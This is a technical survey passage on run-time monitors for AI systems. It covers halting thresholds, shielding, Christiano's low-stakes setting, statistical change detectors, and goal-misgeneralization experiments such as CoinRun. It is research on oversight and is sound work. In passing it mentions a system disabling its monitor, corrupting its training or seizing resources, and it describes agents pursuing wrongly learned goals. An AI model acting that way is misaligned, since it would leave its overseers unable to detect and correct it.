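A monitor can enforce a limit without prediction if the largest possible loss from a single step is known. Let S(t) be the running sum of the score, c the limit, and b the most that S can fall in one step. If the monitor halts the system as soon as S(t) < c + b, the sum never falls below c, because it was at least c + b before the last step. For example, if an owner accepts at most $10 of total damage from a robot whose worst possible move costs $2, the monitor halts the robot once the damage exceeds $8.

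The margin must be larger if the robot is slow to stop. If it makes four more moves before it stops, the margin has to be 5 × $2 = $10, and the monitor must react to the first damage of any size. If the worst move is a fall down the stairs that costs $500, no margin is enough, and the monitor would have to halt the robot before it started. Preventing large, sudden losses requires some form of prediction.

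Schneider's result also assumes that the program cannot change the monitor's code or data, and that the monitor receives correct and complete information about what the program does. Physical systems further limit the monitor's control. Stopping a car's driving software from issuing commands, for example, does not immediately stop the car. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory to cover such cases by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A car's monitor can prevent a steering command, but it can only observe a pedestrian stepping into the road.

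Schneider observes that several monitors running together enforce all their rules. Developers could therefore give each term of a driving reward its own threshold instead of monitoring only the weighted sum. In a sum, fast progress can offset the penalty for running several red lights, but a separate limit on the red-light term would still trigger.

### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

A monitor might do better if it could change what the program does instead of only halting it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compared monitors that only halt with monitors that can also suppress single actions, insert actions of their own, or do both. They required monitors to be sound, meaning that everything visible to the outside world obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed it. Without transparency, a monitor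 could trivially enforce any rule by ignoring the program and always outputting the same harmless sequence.

The extra powers add nothing if the monitor must work in lockstep, passing on each acceptable action before it processes the next. All of these monitors then enforce exactly the safety properties for a program that might perform its actions in any order. Suppose a run is unacceptable so far but could still become acceptable. The monitor has to change it in case the program stops there. But if the program goes on to make the run acceptable, the monitor has altered a run it should have left alone.

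A monitor can do more if it can delay actions. In their later work, Ligatti and colleagues describe a monitor that reports to the program that its actions have taken place, but stores them and releases them only once the whole sequence is acceptable. This can enforce some liveness properties. Their example is a rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back every action until the program performs the audit, and if it never does, none of its actions become visible.

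The same method could enforce "eventually sweep every cell" for a robot that plans its whole route in advance, because the monitor could hold back the route until it includes all 20 cells. It fails for a robot that needs to see the result of each move before choosing the next. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the answer. The monitor can't simulate sending the email, because only a real email will get a real reply. Cars and walking robots need real feedback at every step, so the restriction to safety properties still applies to them. Delay is better suited to a program that edits a batch of files, because the monitor can often keep the changes in a separate copy.

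Inserted actions represent a fallback that does more than stop the robot. For example, the monitor could take over and sweep cell 7 itself. But the monitor would then contain a second cleaning program, which the owner would have to trust instead of the robot's.

### Checking a run without predicting the program

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, consider a judge function J(i, o), which returns true if output o is acceptable for input i and false otherwise. They show that if some outputs pass and others fail, no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary AI program whether all of its outputs will pass. They call this the undecidability of inner alignment.

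The result is an application of Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they are restating established theorems. Informally, suppose a verifier always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, produces an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it, and produces only acceptable outputs if the verifier rejects it. The verifier would be wrong in both cases, so no such verifier exists.

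Other work reaches similar conclusions. According to Melo and colleagues, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the same kind of argument to whether an AI system would harm people, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to derive that sufficiently expressive AI systems behave unpredictably. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive system infallibly, completely and tractably.

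These arguments concern predictions about everything a program might do. A run-time monitor has a much easier task. It is undecidable whether an arbitrary program's score will ever fall below c, but a monitor can decide whether the score fell below c in the first 1,000 steps by computing it after each one. The contrary program in the proof cannot defeat this check, because the monitor makes no prediction for it to contradict. However, the monitor can detect a bad step only once the program has proposed or taken it, and it can't certify that the next step will be good.

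A property that is undecidable for arbitrary programs can still be provable for particular ones. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size. A computer could therefore, in principle, test such a network on all 2^L inputs of L bits. This is impractical even for small inputs. There are 2^100 possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

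Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is close to Holtman's. During deployment, the judge function checks each output before release. If it rejects an output, the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to accept. Every released output therefore passes the test, whatever the network has learned. Melo and colleagues accept that this takes more computing time and may make the system less accurate. They regard defining the judge function as the main difficulty, which is again the problem of outer alignment.

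Their guarantee weakens when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent that acts, reads the result and acts again. The agent may never finish even if each output arrives promptly, and a judge that evaluates single outputs may miss harm caused by a sequence of them. They recommend designs that are certain to finish, such as those with a counter that limits the number of steps. A monitor of the running score doesn't need the agent to finish, because it can check the sum after every output, but a step counter is still useful. However, "halting" in this theory means only that a computation ends, and a driving program can end while the car is still moving.

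Substituting an output also assumes that an acceptable one exists, which is not always true. A chatbot can nearly always decline to answer, but a car approaching a bend too fast may have no acceptable action left. The monitor in such a system needs to intervene while a safe action still exists.

### Shielding

Shielding is a method for working out how early a monitor must intervene. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. A shield therefore blocks both actions that cause a disaster directly and actions that make one unavoidable.

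Developers build the shield before the system runs, in four steps:

1. They write the safety rule as an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions in which some states are unsafe.
2. They write a simplified model of the environment, which lists what might happen after each action. It can leave out detail and probabilities, but it must include everything that can really happen.
3. They combine the two into a game. In each round, the environment chooses what the system observes and the system chooses an action. The system wins if it never reaches an unsafe state.
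4. They compute the winning region W, the set of states from which the system can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does.

The usual way to find W is to start with all the safe states and remove every state in which the environment can leave the system with no action that stays inside the set. Each removal can make other states unsafe, so the computation repeats until nothing changes. When the system is in state g and observes l, the shield allows the actions

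{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ gives the next state of the game.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the inlet valve is open. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. A learning system controls the valve and tries to save energy.

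The shield for this tank forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If the controller opened it at 95 litres, the level could reach 97, 99 and then 101 litres before the valve was allowed to close. A monitor that acted only when the level reached 99 litres would be too late, even with a perfect sensor and no computing delay.

The example also shows why halting can be the wrong fallback. Suppose a monitor freezes the controller when the tank holds 50 litres. The tank could then overflow after 25 seconds if the valve is open, or run dry after 50 seconds if it is closed. Neither position is safe to hold, so the fallback must keep operating the valve. A shield can do this because it always has at least one safe action available.

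Developers can put the shield before the learning system, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones. The second arrangement suits Holtman's purpose better because it works with a finished system that does not take the shield into account. The shield then has to stay in place, because a system trained with one may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

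Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system always obeys the rule and that the shield interferes as little as possible. The shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model would have a nonzero chance of making a later breach unavoidable. Both results hold for any learning algorithm, so they also apply to a system that has learned the wrong goal.

The proof of safety holds only if the environment behaves as the model assumes. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts this as a win for the system, and the shield offers no protection from then on. For example, if a fault raises the inflow to 3 litres per second, the shield still permits the controller to open the valve at 93 litres, and the level could reach 102 litres before the valve is allowed to close.

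A strict shield can also be too cautious when outcomes depend on chance. On a slippery floor, almost every move near an edge carries some risk, so a shield that bans all risk might leave the robot unable to move. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probabilities instead. In one of its test environments, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. The method computes the agent's lowest achievable probability of ever falling in, and the user chooses a threshold for the shield. The software automatically generates a model of the environment from its code, once, before training. This makes shielding much less work in simulation, but a real flat has no such code.

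A shield needs only a rule and a model, not the training objective. For the cleaning robot, a shield could prevent entry to the stairwell with far more certainty than a monitor of the score could. But it would allow the robot to empty flower pots unless someone had written a rule about plants. A score based on the state of the floor would fall while the robot was busy with the pots, even if nobody had foreseen that failure. It seems sensible to use shields for the few severe accidents that developers can describe and model, and the score for slower failures that they did not foresee. Safe-distance rules for cars similarly keep a safe response available. Where nobody can write a model, a learned critic could replace it, but there would be no proof that the rule holds.

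### When a single decision can do little harm

The monitor must rely on correction after the fact for harms that neither a shield nor any other prediction covers. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a "low-stakes" setting in which such correction is enough. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average behaviour over a long period matters. Christiano wanted to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and the correction he had in mind was continual retraining.

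The setting has a formal definition. At each time t, the system receives an input and produces an output y[t]. Let U[t](y) be the expected value of the future if the system outputs y at time t and then behaves as intended for ever. Two numbers describe the stakes:

- ρ is the largest possible difference between U[t](y) and U[t](y′) for any two outputs y and y′. It limits the harm of one decision.
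- k is the latency. Developers can train the system on everything up to time t before it makes the decision at time t + k.

Regret is the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always behaves as intended. The goal is to limit regret to at most the order of ρk√T.

Christiano's argument for k = 1 splits the regret into single decisions. Let y*[t] be the output of the well-behaved system. Since U[t](y[t]) already assumes good behaviour after time t, it equals U[t+1](y*[t+1]). Adding up the differences therefore cancels everything except the two ends:

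U[0](y*[0]) − U[T](y[T]) = Σ (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]))

The right-hand side adds up how much worse each decision was than the well-behaved one. Standard results on learning from a stream of data show that this sum grows at most on the order of √T if the loss function is convex, which means roughly that it has a single valley, so training can't get stuck in a worse one. A neural network's loss isn't convex, but Christiano expected, without proving it, that a similar bound would hold in practice, because training should find a good system about as easily as the bad one.

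Suppose that a cleaning robot's worst decision costs $2 and that retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. Taking the unknown constant in the bound as 1 gives these figures:

| Decisions (T) | Bound on the loss (ρk√T) | Loss if every decision were the worst (ρT) | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $2.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | $0.20 |
| 100,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $200,000,000 | $0.02 |

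The bound is useless for the first 10,000 decisions and becomes valuable only when the system is used for a long time. It is also useless if a single decision can be disastrous. For example, if ρ is $1 million, the bound for a million decisions is $100 billion.

Holtman's monitor halts the system instead of retraining it. Christiano didn't discuss this case, but the detection delay presumably takes the place of the latency. If the monitor stops the system d decisions after it starts to behave badly, those decisions do at most ρd of damage. With d = 100, the robot does at most $200 of damage. This estimate doesn't require convexity or a long service life, because the system no longer has to learn. However, it leaves out the value of the cleaning that the halted robot doesn't do and any harm that the halt causes. It also applies only if the monitor eventually triggers.

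The size of ρ needs care in both cases because ρ includes everything that follows from a decision, even if all later decisions are good. An act that does no harm at the time can therefore still have a very large ρ, and disabling the monitor could be such an act. Christiano's setting likewise excludes systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

If Christiano's expectation about neural networks is right, retraining on a good objective in a low-stakes setting would eventually correct a system that had learned the wrong goal. The monitor therefore adds most where developers retrain the system slowly or, as Holtman originally assumed, not at all after deployment.

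The total harm can be large even when the stakes of each decision are small. Christiano pointed out that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of tiny changes, none of which people understand. A monitor would stop such a decline only if the changes affected the objective's score, and only once it could distinguish them from ordinary variation in that score. If detection took 10,000 decisions instead of 100, the limit on the robot's damage would rise from $200 to $20,000.

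## Detecting a fall in the score and setting the threshold

A system's score varies from run to run even when nothing is wrong. A cleaning robot scores lower in a cluttered flat, and a self-driving car scores lower on a wet evening. A monitor therefore needs a rule for telling when a low score is more than normal variation. That rule determines how often the monitor stops a working system and how long a faulty one keeps running.

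### A threshold taken from training scores

Holtman suggested setting the threshold from the scores seen at design time. The simplest way is to use a quantile. Developers run the finished system for many episodes (an episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single trip), sort the scores, and choose the value that only 0.1% of them fall below. If deployment conditions match those episodes, the monitor halts a healthy system once in 1,000 episodes on average.

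Estimating a quantile this extreme takes a lot of data. With 1,000 recorded scores, the threshold depends almost entirely on the lowest one or two. The scores should also come from episodes that the system did not train on, because its scores on training episodes are probably too high, and a threshold based on them would cause extra false halts.

Suppose the scores of a healthy system follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The 0.1% quantile is then 53.6. If a fault lowers the mean to 85, each episode has a 1.8% chance of scoring below 53.6, so the monitor takes about 55 episodes on average to trigger. In one case in twenty, it takes more than 160.

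These figures assume that the roads in use are as hard as those in training. If they are harder, so that a healthy car averages 90, the same threshold halts it once in 130 episodes instead of once in 1,000. Easier roads make false halts rarer but delay the detection of faults. If a healthy car averages 110 and a fault takes off 15 points, the average delay grows from 55 episodes to about 340.

Developers can shorten the delay by raising the threshold, but this causes more false halts. With the threshold at the 1% quantile, a score of 65.1, the monitor detects the fall to 85 in about 11 episodes. It also halts a healthy system once in 100 episodes. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each complete one episode a day would have ten false halts a day.

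### Adding up small shortfalls

A single-episode threshold ignores most of the evidence. Ten scores in a row between 70 and 90 are very unlikely for a healthy system, but none of them is below 53.6. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to monitor production, adds up such shortfalls. For this example it is

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + 92.5 − x(t)), starting from C(0) = 0

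where x(t) is the score of episode t. The monitor triggers when C exceeds 75.

The value 92.5 is halfway between the healthy and faulty means. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, this choice gives the shortest average delay in detecting that fall among CUSUM tests with the same false-alarm rate. On average, C falls by 7.5 points per episode when the system is healthy, until it reaches zero, and rises by 7.5 when the system is faulty, so a fault takes roughly ten episodes to bring C to 75. For example, the scores 80, 95, 70, 90, 60 and 84 take C to 12.5, 10, 32.5, 35, 67.5 and 76, and the monitor triggers on the sixth.

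Because C cannot go below zero, a long good record does not delay the alarm, as it does with a plain running sum.

Published figures agree with the rough calculation. The test subtracts 0.5 standard deviations per episode and triggers at 5 standard deviations. For these settings, SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, gives an average of 10.38 episodes to detect a fall of one standard deviation and an average of 465 episodes between false alarms. The 465 figure is for a chart that also detects rises. A monitor that detects only falls has half as many false alarms, about one every 931 episodes.

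The last column of this table multiplies the delay by the harm, assuming that each bad episode does $200 of damage.

| Rule | Episodes per false halt | Average delay for a fall to 85 | Damage before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score below the 0.1% quantile | 1,000 | 55 episodes | $10,900 |
| One score below the 1% quantile | 100 | 11 episodes | $2,200 |
| Cumulative sum above 75 | 931 | 10 episodes | $2,100 |

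The cumulative sum is as fast as the loose threshold and causes about a ninth as many false halts. Its advantage is greatest for small, lasting falls. If the mean drops to 55, both the strict threshold and the cumulative sum trigger after two or three episodes.

Some systems may be faulty from their first day in use, because the distribution shift starts when they leave the laboratory. Starting C at half its limit helps detect these faults sooner. In SigmaXL's figures, it reduces the delay from 10.38 episodes to 6.35, while the average gap between false alarms on the two-sided chart drops only from 465 to 430.

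The cumulative sum is also more sensitive to differences between training and deployment conditions. On the harder roads, where acceptable driving averages 90, a standard approximation gives a false halt after about 21 episodes, compared with 130 for the single-episode threshold. This happens because a test that detects small declines also reacts to small, harmless differences. Developers who use such a test need reference scores from conditions close to those in deployment, or a limit loose enough to tolerate the difference.

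### Detecting a decline within an episode

Waiting for an episode to end may be too slow, but a running score can be tested every few steps. However, the rewards of neighbouring steps are not independent. A robot that stumbles is still off balance a moment later, so one stumble lowers many rewards in a row. A test designed for independent rewards will trigger too easily, or will need such a loose threshold that it misses real declines.

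Greenberg and Mannor (2020) designed a test for this problem in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the agent no longer changes after training and that developers have recorded its rewards over many episodes of normal performance. The test uses only the rewards and needs no model of the agent or its environment.

In their recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, rewards remained correlated for hundreds of steps in an episode of 1,000. The rewards' variance also changed during the episode, and the correlation between rewards at two steps depended on when the steps occurred as well as on the gap between them.

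Let X be the list of rewards from an episode of T steps, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, a T-by-T table of how much each reward varies and how closely it moves with each of the others. The test statistic is

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where 1 is a column of T ones. This is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the monitor reports a decline when s falls below a limit. Noisy steps get small weights.

Suppose an episode has two independent steps, whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers each reward by 2. The plain sum falls by 4, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is only 0.4 standard deviations and is easy to mistake for noise. The weighted sum, with weights of 1 and 0.01, falls by 2.02 and has a standard deviation of about 1, so the same fault lowers it by about two standard deviations and is easier to detect.

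Greenberg and Mannor prove that this test is the best possible at a given false-alarm rate if the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and the fault lowers the reward at every step by the same amount. If the rewards are not normally distributed, the test is still at least as powerful as a test of the plain mean when it uses data from very many past episodes. For faults that affect only part of an episode, they propose a second test, which multiplies the shortfalls by the inverse covariance matrix and then adds up only the worst 90% of the steps.

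Setting the limit is harder than in the worked example because standard tables assume independent data, and the data within an episode are correlated. The method instead draws whole episodes at random from the healthy recordings, which preserves these correlations, and joins them into an artificial history. It runs the tests along this history, records the most alarming result, and repeats the process many times. The limit is set so that 5% of the artificial histories would cause an alarm.

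They tried the tests on three simulated tasks:

| Environment | Task | Steps per episode | Healthy episodes recorded | Tests per episode | Changes introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Keep a pole pointing up | 200 | 3,000 | 20 | Cost of effort, noise in the actions, length, mass |
| HalfCheetah | Run as fast as possible | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40 | Cost of effort, mass, gravity |
| Humanoid | Walk without falling | 200 | 5,000 | 10 | Cost of effort, leg size |

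Each test used both a short and a long window of past episodes, either 3 and 30 or 5 and 50. False-alarm rates were close to the intended 5% per 30 episodes in Pendulum and Humanoid, and per 50 episodes in HalfCheetah. In continuous use, this would mean roughly one false alarm every 600 episodes in Pendulum and Humanoid, and every 1,000 in HalfCheetah.

The new tests detected every increase in the penalty for effort and all the added noise in Pendulum, usually within a few episodes. Three standard tests did very poorly on the same changes: the plain mean, CUSUM, and Hotelling's test, which checks for any change in the average of several variables. The plain mean detected no decline in Pendulum even when the penalty for effort tripled. Both look-back periods were useful. In HalfCheetah, the tests detected a 30% rise in the penalty over the short period, but detected a 10% rise only over the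 long one.

CUSUM's failure is consistent with the worked example, where each score covered a whole episode and the scores were independent. Here CUSUM ran on the rewards within episodes, which were correlated. The researchers scaled each step by its usual variation, but this did not account for the correlations. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps than with ten full episodes, because noise in the later steps hid the decline.

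The new tests have weaknesses too. With a longer pole in Pendulum, some rewards fell but those with the largest weights rose slightly, and the basic test missed the change. With a shorter pole, it detected a change even when the overall mean had risen. Greenberg and Mannor regard this as useful early warning, but it would be a false halt for a monitor that should stop only bad behaviour. A mixed test that ran the new statistic alongside standard ones did reasonably well in every scenario and seems the safest choice.

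These experiments are good evidence that a monitor can detect small declines in a noisy reward. They are weaker evidence about learned goals, because every fault came from a change to the environment or the scoring. When the penalty for effort rose, for example, the agent behaved exactly as before but scored lower.

### Tests that run for ever

Even a test on independent data can cause too many false alarms if the monitor repeats it after every case. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with a standard statistical bound that should be wrong 10% of the time, and was when they checked it once. When they checked it repeatedly as data arrived, the share of sequences with at least one error quickly passed 10%.

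Their own method keeps the total under control however long the monitor runs. It tracks a loss, which is a score with the sign reversed, so a rise is bad. It uses two bounds:

- U, an upper bound on the average loss before deployment, which comes from labelled cases that the model did not train on.
- L(t), a lower bound on the average loss over the first t cases in use. With high probability, it holds for all values of t at once.

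The monitor triggers when L(t) > U + ε, where ε is the increase that the owner will tolerate. If the true average loss so far never exceeds the original average by more than ε, the probability that the monitor ever triggers is at most a chosen δ. The guarantee requires losses with a known maximum, independent cases, and true labels, which can arrive late, but conditions can change in any way.

The tolerance separates harmful shifts from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a classifier on distorted images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that consistently did enough harm to trigger the alarm, although it is probably the one that would trouble a person least.

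Because the average covers the whole period of use, a long record of good performance delays the alarm, as with Holtman's running sum. If a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 10,000 cases, and the tolerance is five points, the average takes another 3,334 cases to pass 15%.

The remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of these tests does. This loses the guarantee that the monitor will probably never raise a false alarm, and guarantees only that the first one will take at least 1/δ cases on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another detector of harmful shifts. Its expected delay is longer when the average loss has risen less, so slight faults take much longer to find, as they do with CUSUM.

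Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, take a different approach, based on imaginary bets. The monitor starts with one unit of money. For each new case, it calculates a number p, the share of earlier errors that were at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy can expect to profit. The monitor bets by multiplying its money by

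1 + e(p − 0.5)

where e is −1, 0 or 1, or a mixture of these, and depends only on past results. With e = −1, a surprisingly large error with p = 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4. The monitor triggers when the money reaches c, and the probability that this ever happens by chance is at most 1/c.

The basic version assumes that the order of the cases carries no information, so it can trigger on any change, including a harmless one. The weighted version adapts. When the mix of inputs changes, it gives more weight to the earlier cases that resemble the new ones. Its guarantee then assumes that the relationship between inputs and correct answers is unchanged and that the weights are accurate. (Early versions of the paper left out a condition from the general theorem. The authors later corrected this, and the condition holds in the setting they tested.)

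In data on medical spending, the weighted version avoided a false alarm that the basic one raised when the inputs changed but the predictions remained reliable. For harmful changes in the relationship between inputs and answers, Prinster and colleagues measured the following average delays, in cases after the change, over 200 repetitions:

| Test | Medical spending | Bicycle hire | Superconductors |
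|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted betting test | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas, single test | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| Weighted betting test with restarts | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas, new test at every case | 111 | 154 | 193 |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas, new test every 50 cases | 197 | 241 | 289 |

The first two rows allow a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the other three allow an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases. The betting test was three to five times as fast as the single test, but on two of the three datasets it was little or no faster than the version that starts a new test at every case. The betting test checks whether the errors have changed, while Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether they have become worse by more than the owner will accept, which is closer to what Holtman's monitor needs to detect.

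The practical effect of these delays depends on what counts as a case. A classifier that handles thousands of images an hour gets through 173 cases in minutes. For a driving or walking agent, a case would have to be a whole episode, because the agent's steps are not independent. At $200 each, 173 bad episodes would cost $34,600.

### When the true score is missing

All these tests need the true loss, which many deployed systems cannot compute. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with the output of a second model, trained to predict the first model's errors from the inputs alone. These predictions are often poor, so the method uses them only to flag cases where the error is probably large. The monitor triggers when the share of flagged cases rises too far.

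The false-alarm guarantee now depends on the assumption that the share of cases the second model wrongly flags is, on average, no higher during deployment than before it. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

The researchers tested the method on US census data, using models trained on one state's 2014 records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then applied these models to other states and later years, introducing the shift at case 3,300. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, at case 3,727 on average, or 427 cases after the change. Only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, applied directly to the predicted errors, detected 1% of the harmful shifts, at case 4,945 on average.

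Missing half of the harmful shifts is a serious limitation for a safety monitor. The method also can't detect when the correct answers have changed but the inputs still look normal, because the second model receives only the inputs and its predictions stay the same. If a system has the wrong goal, the method could give warning only if the situations that expose the goal resemble ones where the system had already failed before release.

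A few true labels make the problem much easier. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small labelled sample with a large number of cases that another model has labelled. In the simplest form, their estimate of the average loss is

average loss on the large set, using the model's labels + (average true loss on the small sample − average loss on the small sample, using the model's labels)

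Suppose the labelling model's labels give an error rate of 8% over 1,000 cases. People check 50 more cases and find an error rate of 14%, while the model's labels for the same 50 give 10%. The model's rate is four percentage points too low on those 50, so the corrected estimate is 8 + 4 = 12%.

This estimate is correct on average however bad the labelling model is, because the checked cases measure the model's bias. A bad model only makes the estimate noisier, which delays detection. The false-alarm guarantee is the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's and needs no assumption about the labelling model. It does require the checked cases to be a random sample of current use, so checking only customer complaints would invalidate it. Zhang and colleagues report more accurate and timely detection than earlier methods in image classification, telecommunications, and monitoring one language model with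 another as judge. Their test still averages over the whole period of use, so a fault that starts late takes longer to detect.

This design seems the most promising for objectives that a system can only partly compute. The walking robot that cannot measure its own speed could use an estimator to supply the missing reward term in everyday use, and motion tracking in occasional, randomly chosen sessions could measure the estimator's error.

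### One very bad episode

Statistical tests combine many small pieces of evidence, so some are slow to detect a single disaster. In the betting test, even the largest error ever seen multiplies the money by at most 1.5. The monitor therefore needs at least 12 cases to reach the 100 units that correspond to a 1% false-alarm rate, however large the first error was. Tests that require the loss to have a maximum have a similar problem, since a fatal crash can't count for more than that maximum.

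The single-episode threshold and CUSUM do not have this limitation. In the worked example, a single score below 17.5 takes C from zero to above 75. A sensible monitor would therefore combine a hard threshold on single scores with a slower test for gradual decline, with both thresholds set so that their combined false-halt rate is acceptable. Greenberg and Mannor's method of drawing whole episodes can set the thresholds for several tests together.

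If each bad episode costs $200, replacing the strict threshold with CUSUM saves the owner about $8,800. But no rule in this section reduces the loss from the first bad episode, however large that loss is.

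## Experiments with agents that learned the wrong goal

Some researchers have trained agents that stay competent under a distribution shift but pursue the wrong goal, a failure they call goal misgeneralization. Greenberg and Mannor did not test agents with the wrong goal. The misgeneralizing agents may not have a learned goal in the strict sense, since nobody has shown that they search internally for good options.

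None of these researchers ran a monitor that read the true reward, so we have to use the rules of each environment and the published results to infer what one would have registered.

### A coin that moves

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles. The only way to earn points is to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the level. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably.

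The researchers then put the coin in random places that the player could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and got to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It seems to have learned to move right, which had worked just as well in training and was probably easier to learn.

The agent still picks up many coins, evidently most of them by accident, because they lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and their agent scored almost the same as before.

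A monitor would detect nothing unusual while the agent jumped over the coin, because the score stays at 0, as it does in the early part of every training level. The first sign of trouble comes at the far wall, where the level used to end with 10 points but now continues. In a typical run that Langosco and colleagues published, the agent was next to the wall after about 35 steps, whereas a level in Armstrong and colleagues' version can last 1,000. A monitor that halted the agent after 200 steps without a coin would cut most of the wait. It would still react only after the mistake, although here the mistake does no damage and the agent could go back.

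The monitor can also count failures over many levels. It can't halt the agent after one failed level, because a healthy agent sometimes dies too. Suppose a healthy agent misses the coin in 5% of levels, and the monitor checks levels in sets of ten and triggers if the agent fails four or more in a set. A healthy agent would trigger it about once in 1,000 sets. The agent that misses 41% of moved coins would trigger it in the first set 64% of the time, and within two sets 87% of the time.

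This calculation is too favourable, because moving the coin may also make the levels harder. Armstrong and colleagues' company, Aligned AI, has a proprietary method, ACE, for inferring an agent's intended reward. An agent retrained with ACE turned back for coins it had passed, but got only 71.70% of them. The same monitor would halt this much better agent in 31% of sets. A threshold based on the original levels would detect the wrong goal quickly, but it would also stop an agent that had largely learned the right one.

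Langosco and colleagues also looked for a way to tell whether an agent has learned the wrong goal or is simply incompetent, since either can produce a low score. They calculated how likely it was that an agent's path came from heading for some square on the map rather than from fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. The probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for paths on a 20-by-20 grid that led to the wrong place, and 0.07 for paths that imitated a confused agent. This distinction would be useful after a monitor raises an alarm, because a competent agent can do more damage, but the researchers say that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

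### How rarely training can reveal the difference

A small change to training prevents much of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level handled coins placed anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when such levels are too rare to help. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can lose more than some amount C of the true score there. On the other levels, pursuing the wrong goal perfectly also earns the best true score. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let

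- α be the share of distinguishing levels in training,
- β be their share in deployment, and
- ε be how far below the best possible average score training may stop.

If α ≤ ε, there is a system that would pass training, pursue the wrong goal perfectly in deployment, and score more than βC below the best possible average there. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is small enough to pass. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Which goal an agent learns depends on the network and the training method.

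The result also indicates how large a drop in score the monitor has to detect. Suppose α and ε are both 1% and C is 0.8. If 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing, the average score is more than 0.72 below the best possible, which any sensible test would detect almost immediately. If only 2% are distinguishing, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of just over 0.016, which a test of the average would take a long time to detect. But this loss comes from one level in 50 and is large on each of them, so a threshold on individual scores could detect the first one.

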